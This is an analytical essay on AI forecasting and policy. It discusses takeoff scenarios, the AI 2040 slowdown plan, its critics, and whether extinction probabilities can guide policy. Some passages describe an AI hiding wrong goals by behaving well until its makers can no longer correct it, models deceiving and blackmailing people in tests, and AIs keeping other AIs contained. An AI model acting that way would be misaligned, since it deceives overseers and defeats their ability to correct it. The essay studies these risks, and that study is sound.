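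Their point weakens Kurzweil's claim of inevitability as much as Joy's claim that there are no brakes. It also leaves a government more to do than either man's view does, because the government can strengthen the institutions that steer technology without first deciding whether the optimist or the pessimist is right.

But social steering takes time. Campaigners had years to organise against genetically modified crops, and shops could take the food off their shelves. Scott Alexander concluded while working on *AI 2027* that a fast takeoff would leave no time for a public campaign. Brown and Duguid give good reasons to expect correction when change is slow, visible and reversible, but forecasters of a fast takeoff expect change that is none of these.

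### Altman's gentle singularity

Company leaders now write aspirational forecasts too, and they can act on them. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) announces that "the takeoff has started" and expects intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s. He writes that progress will obviously be quite different if AI lets researchers do a decade's work in a year or a month. He calls the present use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also suggests that robots may soon build other robots, and that scientists might go from solving high-energy physics one year to beginning space colonisation the next.

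Less than a tenth of the essay concerns AI that acts against people's wishes. Near the start, Altman notes that a small misalignment could do a lot of harm when hundreds of millions of people use the same system. Near the end, he proposes first to "solve the alignment problem", so that AI robustly pursues what people collectively want in the long run, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He gives no method for the first step and doesn't discuss what to do if superintelligence is ready before that step is finished. His one example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling against their own long-term wishes and has done harm, but which a company can switch off.

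Altman's reassurance is mostly about how the change will feel. He expects living through it to be "impressive but manageable", because wonders quickly become routine. Hillis told Joy much the same thing. Neither reassurance addresses control, since people can feel comfortable with a change they can no longer reverse. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when the default is that it won't.

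Altman argues that society is resilient and will learn from its mistakes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, responded to this argument in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Rodriguez suggested that OpenAI would learn from a recent security incident involving it and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and asked why companies couldn't go on fixing problems as they appeared. Kokotajlo replied that trial and error works only when people can see the errors. A capable AI with the wrong goals might realise that its makers would correct it. It could then behave well, so that testers saw nothing wrong, until its makers could no longer correct it.

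The disagreement is therefore about whether the worst failures will give any warning. Many smaller failures do, and Altman's approach suits those, but he offers no reason to think the worst ones will.

*The Gentle Singularity* plays down uncontrolled change more than Altman has elsewhere. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and at the end of November 2026 he and OpenAI's Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. He evidently knows the argument about uncontrolled change, but planners who read only this essay would hardly encounter it.

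### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written two long essays, one on the hopes for AI and one on its dangers. In the hopeful one, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" compressing 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. That progress might prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease, eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan. He hardly discussed loss of control. He wrote that most people underestimated both the benefits and the risks, and that his company usually concentrated on the risks because markets would deliver many of the benefits anyway. In this essay he wanted to describe something worth fighting for.

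The second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), is almost entirely about danger. It starts with AI systems that act against their makers' intentions. Amodei rejects the view that such systems will inevitably seek power, which he thinks relies too heavily on abstract reasoning. But he considers training unpredictable enough for some of them to turn out badly, and notes that models have deceived and blackmailed people in tests. He next discusses individuals who use AI to kill on a large scale, quoting Joy at length and taking a heading from Joy's phrase "a surprising and terrible empowerment". He then covers tyranny, mass unemployment and unforeseen side effects. His remedies include training models on written principles, studying what happens inside them, legally requiring companies to disclose risks, and limiting chip exports.

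Together, the two essays don't play down the danger. The second came out fifteen months after the first, but the first at least warned readers that it left out half the subject, a warning Altman's essay lacks.

Amodei's view of what anyone can do is more open to criticism. He thinks stopping or even substantially slowing AI is untenable, because if one company or country held back, others would carry on. Kurzweil said much the same about nanotechnology. The claim is convenient for someone whose company is competing to build AI. That doesn't make it false, but planners should want better evidence for it than his word.

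### AI 2040, a hopeful scenario built around the danger

In July 2026 Kokotajlo and five co-writers published *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's follow-up to its grim scenario *AI 2027*. They describe the new scenario as a recommendation, "not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence is on course for 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to slow development, and it arrives in 2040.

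Axios' *First look* lists the problems that the team hopes to blunt by slowing down, among them loss of control, mass unemployment and power in too few hands. Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the text but isn't one of its named authors, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. The team estimates that they could find 98.5 percent.
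2. They move those chips into licensed data centres that each side can audit, so neither has to trust the other.
3. In the early 2030s, companies build more capable AI under a shared ceiling, which both governments raise at the same rate.
4. In the mid-2030s everyone pauses at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Guards and other AIs keep these systems inside secure data centres, where they work on alignment and on most other problems.
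5. In 2040, once researchers are very confident in the AIs' goals, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Elected and other leaders keep control of everyday policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

Rodriguez and Cox set out four principles that accompany the steps. Governments should buy time, make AI research completely transparent, spread AI widely and keep the slowdown reversible. Reversibility matters because, if the deal collapsed, the world would by then have 10 or 100 times as much computing power, and a renewed race would go even faster than the one the deal had stopped. The team therefore wants both sides to be able to destroy data centres built under the agreement if it breaks down.

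Alexander gives several reasons for not going even more slowly. Arms-control deals tend to collapse, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did after barely two years. China or America might use the missing 1.5 percent of chips for a secret project, which the team calculates would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion. And as chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI would eventually run on hardware too small for inspectors to find. The team chose its timetable by weighing these risks against the risk of moving too fast.

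The benefits are as lavish as any Kurzweil describes. By the middle of the decade, one disease after another is cured. Only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs in 2036 and 2037, and a "citizen's dividend" supports the rest. It rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million by 2035, doubling about every four months. The team explains this growth by tying the dividend to the supply of computing power, but readers who doubt the rest of the story are unlikely to find this reassuring.

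Plan A's writers put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, those figures imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. He compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone and recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

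It would be hard to accuse him of playing down uncontrolled change, but some people think Plan A still does. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but doubted that it would work as written. He expects people who use AI to study alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead, when the honest answer would be to back off. His reaction appears in thezvi's collection *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The technologist Ramez Naam worried instead about uncontrolled government power, and called the plan's controls on computing "a recipe for authoritarianism", whatever its writers intended.

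### "Selective Optimism"

The most useful criticism came from Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher. The AI Futures Project had paid him as a part-time consultant on *AI 2040*, mostly to criticise drafts. The team asked him to publish his remaining objections at the launch, and didn't review the resulting piece, *Selective Optimism*, beforehand.

Ngo first objects that the scenario is neither a forecast nor a set of recommendations. He calls it an "optimistic forecast", in which the writers decide how much better events should turn out than expected. The format is useful for showing how the details of a good future might fit together, but readers can't tell which events the writers want, which they merely tolerate, and which they dislike but included for realism.

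Ngo's main example is the handover in 2040. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and the AIs take over the following year. He would want it to go far more slowly, since most people could neither understand nor consent to such a change in two years. Readers can't tell from the story whether the writers agree with him but think nothing slower is politically possible, or are content with the pace.

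Ngo has a similar worry about the promise of "five centuries in five years". He argues that hardly anyone wants that much change so quickly, and that safety advocates who present it as the hopeful case may make slower and better outcomes look unrealistic. He advised the team to remove every date after the deal, because the pace from then on should depend on what researchers discover and what citizens vote for. The team did not follow this advice and put 2040 in the title.

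According to thezvi, many readers struggled to separate hope from realism. Thomas Larsen, one of the writers, pointed to a supplement that sorts the scenario into aspirational and realistic parts, which answers the complaint for anyone who opens it. thezvi adds that a story has to follow one path, that critics would have mocked one without dates, and that the writers would themselves prefer a slower handover. This last remark supports Ngo's point, since someone who read only the story wouldn't know it. Readers who are told that the whole scenario is a recommendation know how to interpret the deal with China, but not the year 2040.

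Ngo's second complaint is that the story treats a race between America and China as the default. He expects AI to cause so much political trouble inside both countries that their leaders will become cautious well before superintelligence. Republicans and Democrats each fear what the other side might do with AI, and China's rulers care more about stability than about speed. If safety advocates keep telling governments that a race is the default, they may help start one. He would rather build a treaty on existing domestic laws, partly because leaders could use a deal imposed from the top to increase their own power at home.

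thezvi replied that Americans and Chinese officials plainly don't trust each other, and that a scenario which ignored this would have struck people in Washington as naive. That may be true of the audience, but it doesn't settle whether Ngo is right about the countries.

Ngo's third complaint is that the team accepts takeoff too uncritically. He points to a gap between what AI can do in tests and what it has changed. He suggests that if people ten or twenty years ago had seen the test scores of 2026, they would have guessed that AI had already gained enormous political power or wiped out much office work. It had done neither when he wrote. He isn't sure why, but suggests that the models may rely on memorised material more than people do, that slow steps elsewhere in the economy may hold them back, or that large numbers of clever agents may be bad at building on one another's work. Ngo expects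 control over AI to matter in 10 to 20 years about as much as control over the American or Chinese military does now. That would be a very fast change by historical standards, but not a sudden jump to world domination.

Kokotajlo said he sympathised with Ngo's criticisms in general but objected to the word "uncritically". He said he had been publishing predictions about AI's effects on society since 2021 and that most had held up. He had overestimated AI-powered persuasion, but AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted. He also argued that companies' use of AI to speed up AI research counts as a real-world effect, probably the most important of all, and said it was happening faster than almost anyone had expected.

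Kokotajlo's record is a good reason to take his forecasts seriously, and the revenue is a fair answer to anyone who thinks AI has changed nothing. But faster research inside a few companies doesn't close the gap Ngo described, because it could raise test scores further while the rest of the economy changes as slowly as before. Kokotajlo's forecasts require it to produce power over the outside world too, and neither his past accuracy nor the companies' sales can show that it will.

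He has moved some way towards Ngo's position on the race. According to Rodriguez and Cox, by late July he thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He reasons that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow China too. If he is right, an American law would gain some time even if China never signed anything.

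## The case that speculation draws planning away from the present

Ngo and Kokotajlo disagree about how fast AI will change the world, but both think the question is worth years of work. Other critics doubt that it is. They think hopeful and fearful forecasters make the same mistake by asking planners to spend limited time and money on a future nobody can know.

Much of the argument comes from *If and Then* (2007), by the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann. He was writing about nanotechnology and the hope that it would lead to human enhancement, such as implants that connect minds to machines or treatments that end ageing. He objected to ethicists who discussed technologies nobody knew how to build as if they were about to arrive, whether the ethicists welcomed or condemned them. He did not object to debates about things that already existed, such as Viagra and cosmetic surgery.

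### How an "if" becomes a "then"

Nordmann noticed a pattern in these discussions. Writers begin a sentence with an "if" about a possible technology and end it with a "then" about a problem that needs attention now. By the "then", they have stopped treating the technology as doubtful. One such argument is that if molecular factories are achievable within 20 to 50 years, we must prepare for global abundance and reorganise our economies. Another is that if machines come to act more independently, we must change the criminal law to hold them responsible.

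He illustrates the pattern with immortality. He considers it perfectly legitimate to argue that if doctors could ever stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the other version of the argument, anyone who now doubts that research will deliver immortality within a relevant time is complicit in murder. But that person has only expressed a doubt, and there is no treatment yet to withhold. Making that accusation requires assuming that the research would succeed in time to save people, which is what the doubter questions.

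An example with invented numbers shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose a research programme has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a million people from ageing, and the same money would certainly save 200,000 people from malaria. The research would save 100 lives on average, so it would be hard to call refusing to fund it murder. If it had a 1 in 100 chance of saving 100 million people, it would save a million on average and would be the better choice. The moral conclusion depends on the odds, which the shortened sentence omits.

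The accusation of murder is Nordmann's wording. He quotes the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who said only that he saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing one by defeating ageing.

Nordmann found the same pattern in an early argument about AI. In 2006 Nick Bostrom wrote that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann complained that this put the burden of proof on the wrong side, as creationists do when they demand absolute proof of evolution. But Bostrom asked people only to consider a possibility, which looks like good advice twenty years later, with AI already doing skilled work unaided.

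### Nordmann's three objections

One objection is that this kind of foresight relies on credulity. Nordmann cites the draft minutes of a workshop on connecting brains to computers. Paralysed patients could spell out words at 40 bits a minute, up from 2 bits four years earlier, and the minutes suggested that at a similar rate of progress they might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Two figures can't support that forecast, because the result depends on how they are extended. A straight line through them reaches about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or some 22 letters, while multiplying by twenty every four years gives 1.4 million bits, or nearly 180,000 letters a minute, far faster than anyone can talk. Nordmann also doubts that the patients were on the way to transmitting thoughts. They were controlling a device by concentrating, and researchers didn't know whether a thought has a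 location in one person's brain.

Nordmann argues that forecasters also confuse physical with technical possibility. Something is physically possible if no law of nature forbids it, and technically possible if people can build it. A bridge from Ireland to Newfoundland breaks no law of physics, but no government should plan its ports around one. In a talk reported in the blog post *Against nanoethics*, Nordmann said he was "overtaxed" as a citizen if he had to prepare for everything the laws of nature allow. The distinction is useful, but experts can misjudge what people can build, as Vannevar Bush did with intercontinental rockets.

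Nordmann also objects that speculation uses up ethical concern, which is scarce. While ethicists discussed machines that might one day read thoughts, surgeons were already treating tremors and depression with deep brain stimulation, which uses electrodes implanted in the brain. The treatment can affect a patient's mood as well as movement, and Nordmann thought it deserved the ethicists' attention more than mind-reading machines did.

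Nordmann and the science policy scholar Arie Rip later restated this objection in *Mind the gap revisited* (2009). Other ethicists had suggested that it is better to raise an irrelevant concern than to be unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this comparison leaves out what else people could have done with the effort. They named neglected topics, including the remote monitoring of patients, but didn't measure how much attention speculation had taken from these topics.

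The remaining objection is that questions about enhanced people are unintelligible. Nordmann argues that we can't imagine being something other than what we are, so we have no standpoint from which to judge whether a remade humanity would be better. He asks whether a crowd of Gandhis and Martin Luther Kings would be an improvement or would start beating one another up. Enthusiasts avoid the problem by treating a person as a set of functions, such as intelligence and strength, and improving them one at a time without asking how they fit together in a life.

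This argument has some force against Moravec, who hoped people would be proud of the machines that displaced them. It has little force against forecasts of AI that escapes control, because people can understand what it would mean for an AI to shut down a power grid without imagining what it is like to be that AI.

Nordmann does allow one use of far-fetched scenarios. Philosophers have long invented them to learn from them without believing them. A stress test uses a scenario in much the same way, so his complaint about credulity counts more against committing to a speculative forecast than against including it in a stress test. The scarcity objection also counts against including it, because every extra scenario takes up somebody's time.

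### What people asked about global warming

Nordmann contrasts this with another "if" sentence: if current warming trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades. People responded by asking whether the trend was real, whether it would continue and what could stop it, rather than by working out an ethics for life under water. They could look for answers to these questions in the present and the past.

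Planners can treat AI in the same way. Take the claim that if AI automates AI research, governments will have only months to react. Before debating what governments should do in those months, a planner would ask how much of the research AI does now, whether that share is rising, and whether progress speeds up as it rises. Companies can measure the first two, and researchers can at least study the third. The answers will be less certain than those about the climate, because climate scientists have a physical model and nobody has a settled theory connecting an AI's abilities with its effect on the world.

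Nordmann expected readers to object that some extrapolations are reasonable. He answered that people can identify these by looking at which visions researchers use to justify work that already has funding, without having to rank scenarios by plausibility. In 2007 that test would have excluded most talk of superintelligence. Superintelligence now passes, because Altman and other company leaders openly describe it as a goal of the research they pay for. Nordmann would still want people to ask why anyone should build it before they ask what life will be like afterwards.

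### Which issues deserve the effort

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that if ethicists refused to discuss anything too speculative, science would go ahead without ethical guidance, and some of the most important projects in ethics would have to stop. Her point about guidance is strong, because by the time a technology is certain enough to satisfy the critics, its developers may have fixed the design and spent the money. Roache called speculation a red herring. She thought ethicists should work on whatever is most valuable, even if it is neither the most current issue nor the most likely one.

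She pointed out that an unlikely event can still deserve preparation if it would be bad enough. Her example was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that people had sued to stop because they feared it might destroy the Earth. Sven Ove Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), quotes the passage and replies that particles from space constantly hit the Earth with at least as much energy as the collider's, and have not destroyed it.

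Roache and Nordmann partly agree. Nordmann and Rip accept that speculation is part of how ethics works, and Roache's advice to pick the most valuable issues matters only because effort is limited. Roache and Nordmann differ over dangers that are very unlikely but very grave. Roache would weigh the gravity against the odds, while Nordmann first wants a reason to believe the technology is coming. Diane Michelfelder's *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011) sides with Roache, arguing that speculation can bring out values and questions people would otherwise overlook.

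Hansson thinks the answer depends on which job an ethicist is doing. Some ethicists build general moral theories, and an example is relevant to a theory if the theory is meant to cover it. A theory of personal identity for every conceivable conscious being has to deal with uploaded and duplicated minds, but one that covers only the kinds of creature we know doesn't, just as a theory of how birds fly doesn't have to fit butterflies. Applied ethicists help with practical decisions in medicine, engineering and public policy, and Hansson argues that unrealistic scenarios harm this work whenever they draw attention away from urgent problems. Planning for AI is applied work, so it has to meet this stricter standard.

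He is especially wary of "mere possibility arguments", in which someone reasons that A could lead to B, B would be terrible, and so nobody should do A. Sometimes they are sound. If a visitor to a weapons factory puts a new pistol to his head for fun, the possibility that it is loaded is reason enough to stop him. But people can invent such an argument against almost any action, and often an equally good one for it. For example, it is conceivable that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, but it is just as conceivable that the vaccine prevents autism.

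Evidence can refute many such claims, as Hansson shows. Researchers have found no difference in autism rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has proposed a plausible way for the vaccine to cause autism. In 1969 some people feared that a substance called "polywater" would turn all the world's water into polywater, until scientists showed that it didn't exist. Precautions can also outlast the reasons for them. In the early 1980s many countries responded to HIV by banning men who have sex with men from ever giving blood. Better tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but many countries still had one in 2020.

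Superintelligence is harder to dismiss than polywater because nobody can compare planets that have it with planets that don't. Forecasters can also propose a mechanism, since AI already does part of the research that produces better AI. Thorstad's arguments about diminishing returns and bottlenecks are the kind of answer Hansson asks for, but they don't rule out AI that is modestly more capable than people.

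### Eighty-one papers on AI

In debates about AI, Nordmann's scarcity objection has become known as the distraction argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites several people who make it, including the editors of *Nature*, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch. Kaltheuner would rather people focused on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy.

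Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, examined the academic literature on AI as a threat to humanity's survival, drawing partly on Nordmann. On 27 September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that combined AI with terms such as "human extinction" or mentioned "rogue AI". They found 233 records, then removed 45 duplicates, 78 papers after screening abstracts and 29 after closer reading, which left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each remaining paper.

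Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people. A considerable share connect the loss of control with consciousness, sentience or other inner states, usually without evidence that a machine could have them. Bareis and colleagues found AGI so poorly defined that they call it a mindset more than a theory. They also found probability estimates throughout the papers. One paper gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving within a few years, and another speculates that AI agents built on language models could cut the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 percent. Bareis and colleagues think such figures mostly make their writers seem authoritative. Thorstad's is one of the very few papers that discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, data centres and politics.

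Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise. Wishful worries are problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones. They recommend moving attention from the worst possible consequences to the present conditions that any of them would require. They also suggest asking, for example, whether a forecast assumes exponential growth, whether it accounts for who owns the infrastructure, and whether its writers gain from the attention.

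Those are good questions, and the recommendation is close to Nordmann's point about the climate. The conclusion about plausibility is harder to accept, because weak papers about a danger don't show that the danger is small. For example, Kokotajlo worries about an AI that behaves well until nobody can correct it. Such an AI would need goals and the ability to plan, but not consciousness.

The choice of papers matters too. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the two databases they searched don't cover every publication or scientific view. The databases miss many of the blogs and institute reports in which people forecast superhuman AI. The search is also more than two years old, and closed before the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario full of topics the papers leave out, including computing power, espionage and rivalry with China. It also came before much of the rise METR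 measured in the work AI systems can do unaided.

Nobody in this debate has shown that work on future dangers has crowded out research on present ones, and some figures suggest otherwise. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) estimates that papers on topics such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. It also compares more than 400 people working on responsible AI at Microsoft with perhaps 125 working on alignment at all companies combined. These rough figures come from one side of the argument and are weak evidence of what ministers and newspapers pay attention to, but they make it hard to believe that speculation has taken over the research.

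### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer planners a less speculative picture of AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Both transformed society, but over decades and with people still in control.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start using the products, and organisations slowly rearrange themselves around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electricity did little for measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign the whole layout of their factories to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted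 for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

They expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet recognized the condition.

On this view, AI does good or harm when people use it, so societies have many chances to steer it even if AI methods improve very quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to recursive self-improvement, arguing that an AI can't overcome external obstacles by improving its own design. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk that research might show to be zero. They would rather make society resilient to shocks in general than build policy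 around that risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor look ahead to a world in which AI is far more advanced and a growing share of human work consists of controlling it, but they decline to look further. They write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would be like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. When the AI Futures Project asks what they think 2027 will look like, they answer that it will be much like 2025. They add in their guide that writing scenarios for later years makes sense only if one accepts the other side's view of the world.

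The analogy is persuasive about details but less so about the general direction. A minister told about electric light in 1780 still could not have written safety rules for a power grid. But nobody in 1780 was trying to build a power grid, whereas several very rich companies are now trying to build the ultraintelligent machine that Good described in 1965. Planners therefore already know what these companies are attempting, though the attempts may fail.

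Narayanan and Kapoor also justify not looking further by rejecting a fast takeoff, which is itself a forecast. If they are right, the next stage will emerge slowly and planners can wait for it. If a takeoff lasts a year or two, as in *AI 2027*, the next stage will arrive while governments are still adapting to this one. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint article by the two camps, describes the same split between those who expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade and those who expect gradual improvement from year to year.

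### Late preparation

The AI Futures Project answered the analogy by arguing that when a crisis comes, people blame themselves and earlier generations for not preparing sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor hadn't said how far off the next stage was, so the team guessed 50 to 100 years, roughly the gap between industrialisation and electrification. Even then, it argued, some early effort would be worthwhile. It gave four examples of late preparation that people now regret:

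- Countries didn't build enough nuclear power to limit climate change.
- The United States let its federal debt reach $36 trillion.
- Doctors prescribed antibiotics so freely that some bacteria now resist almost all of them.
- Major cities built too few houses.

These problems are quite different from superintelligence because each grew from a trend that people could measure, through a mechanism they understood. People can calculate a debt, and Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistant bacteria in 1945. These problems resemble Nordmann's example of global warming far more than his example of immortality, and his argument doesn't rule out acting early on them.

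Governments went on borrowing and residents went on opposing new houses because other people would bear much of the cost. A lack of foresight wasn't the main obstacle either, so a longer list of possible futures would have done little to help. The nuclear example partly supports the other side. Fear of accidents was one reason countries stopped building reactors, so when the team wishes people had not "sabotaged" the nuclear power they had, it is partly regretting too much precaution.

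People also remember actual crises better than predicted ones that never happened. Hardly anyone now credits the governments of 2000 for declining to restrict research in response to Joy's warning about self-copying nanomachines.

The AI Futures Project gives a better example elsewhere in the same essay. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. One extrapolated the growth in cases and feared a pandemic, while the other reasoned that the world seldom changes quickly and thought the worst outcomes unlikely. The first school was right, and waiting for more certainty would have wasted valuable time. AI also has a trend to extrapolate, since METR's figures imply that the length of task a leading model could finish doubled about every three months between March 2024 and February 2026. But the workshop on brain implants shows how badly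 people can misjudge where a trend is heading, and people may still be able to control an AI that can do longer tasks.

The team concedes that dangers become harder to foresee and prevent the further away they are. Its examples do show that some remedies are slow. A country that turned back to nuclear power today might need decades to build the reactors. Planners can safely put off a remedy if it takes less time than the warning they will have. Suppose a law on liability for harm done by AI takes a year to pass, and technology for checking compliance with an AI treaty takes ten years to develop. With two years' warning, a government could safely put off the law but not the technology. With the decades of warning that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, it could put off both.

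## Whether probabilities for unprecedented events can guide policy

Some preparations take so long that a government has to start them before anyone knows whether the danger is real. It has to weigh the cost of preparing against the chance of disaster. With superhuman AI, the chance is much harder to judge than the cost. People who have spent months on the question give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred, and some critics think none of these estimates should influence policy.

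### The break-even probability

The case for acting on small chances is a short piece of arithmetic. Suppose a policy costs C and removes a share r of the risk of a loss L. It also does side harm h, whether or not the disaster was ever coming. If the probability of disaster is p, the policy saves p × r × L on average, so it pays when

p > (C + h) / (rL)

Suppose the loss would be 1,000 units, and the policy would halve the risk at a cost of 5 units. The break-even probability is then 5/500, or 1 percent. If the policy also does 10 units of harm, perhaps by slowing medical research, the break-even probability rises to 15/500, or 3 percent.

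Expert estimates fall on both sides of these lines. In late 2022 a forecasting tournament asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the results:

| Estimate | Probability | Policy with a 1% break-even | Policy with a 3% break-even |
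|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, lower quartile | 0.25% | Reject | Reject |
| AI experts, median | 3% | Adopt | Break even |
| AI experts, upper quartile | 12% | Adopt | Adopt |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | Reject | Reject |
| Superforecasters, upper quartile | 1% | Break even | Reject |

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a contest entry by Bates, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 percent. At that probability, only the harmless policy is worth adopting, so two people who agree on the odds can still disagree about a policy if they disagree about whether it is harmful.

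The formula also needs p to be the chance of disaster without the policy, and a commenter on the 2024 essay noticed that a forecaster's estimate may already assume the policy. If a forecaster says 1 percent because she expects governments to regulate AI, a government can't use her figure as a reason not to regulate. Astronomers avoid this problem by working out where an asteroid will go if nobody diverts it. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable anyway so they can sell them.

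### Where the numbers come from

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of extinction, but not to people making them or companies using them. Their reason is that a government owes an explanation to the people it restricts. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Car insurers do this with past accidents, and choosing a different group of drivers might change their estimates by 20 percent or so, an error they can tolerate. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these helps anyone judge whether a company will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Deaths that AI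 has already caused wouldn't help much either. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that they would probably suggest a very low chance of extinction, but only from today's AI, not the future systems people worry about.

Another way to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event is to work from a precise model. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI forecasters have no comparable model. Some assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but this assumption is shaky and has no bearing on whether people would stay in control.

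That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Few people in the tournament used quantitative models. Participants speculated, for example, that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record doesn't justify trusting their probabilities for rare events, because nobody can measure skill at judging such events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. Their scores would be nearly identical, because they differ only on very unlikely events. Showing reliably which was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

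This exaggerates the difficulty, because someone testing a forecaster can choose the questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 500 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. If the forecaster were right, about five of the events would happen, and the chance that none would is below 1 percent. So if none did, that would be strong evidence that the forecaster exaggerates. Narayanan and Kapoor's better objection is that skill at forecasting one kind of event may not transfer to another. For example, a record of accurate election forecasts is no reason to believe someone who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

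### Policies that might backfire

Even a reliable p wouldn't be enough, because the formula also depends on r. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that nobody is sure even whether a policy would help or harm. Limiting who can build powerful AI might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also leave much of the world relying on a few models, so that an attacker who found a flaw in one could exploit it wherever that model was used.

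If a restriction has a 70 percent chance of halving the risk and a 30 percent chance of raising it by half, it removes a fifth of the risk on average instead of half. The level of risk at which the harmful policy becomes worthwhile then rises from 3 percent to 7.5 percent. If the two effects are equally likely, the policy removes no risk on average, so it is never worthwhile, however great the danger. Anyone who wants to restrict AI has to answer the objection that a restriction might raise the risk, and a better estimate of the danger won't help them.

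Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on moral grounds that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection applies to requiring a licence to develop certain AI models, which limits freedom, but not to paying for defences against AI attacks. They say many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024 did so because they thought the government was exceeding its authority.

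The AI Futures Project asks whether their own concerns would pass this test, since they also want governments to worry about AI entrenching discrimination. Read strictly, the principle would rule out many laws that most people accept. A looser version, which requires stronger evidence for restrictions than for subsidies, is easier to defend. A planner can apply it by counting lost freedom as part of h, although nobody knows how to quantify it.

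In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development was likely to increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander replied in a comment that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander would also require them to help if it is high.

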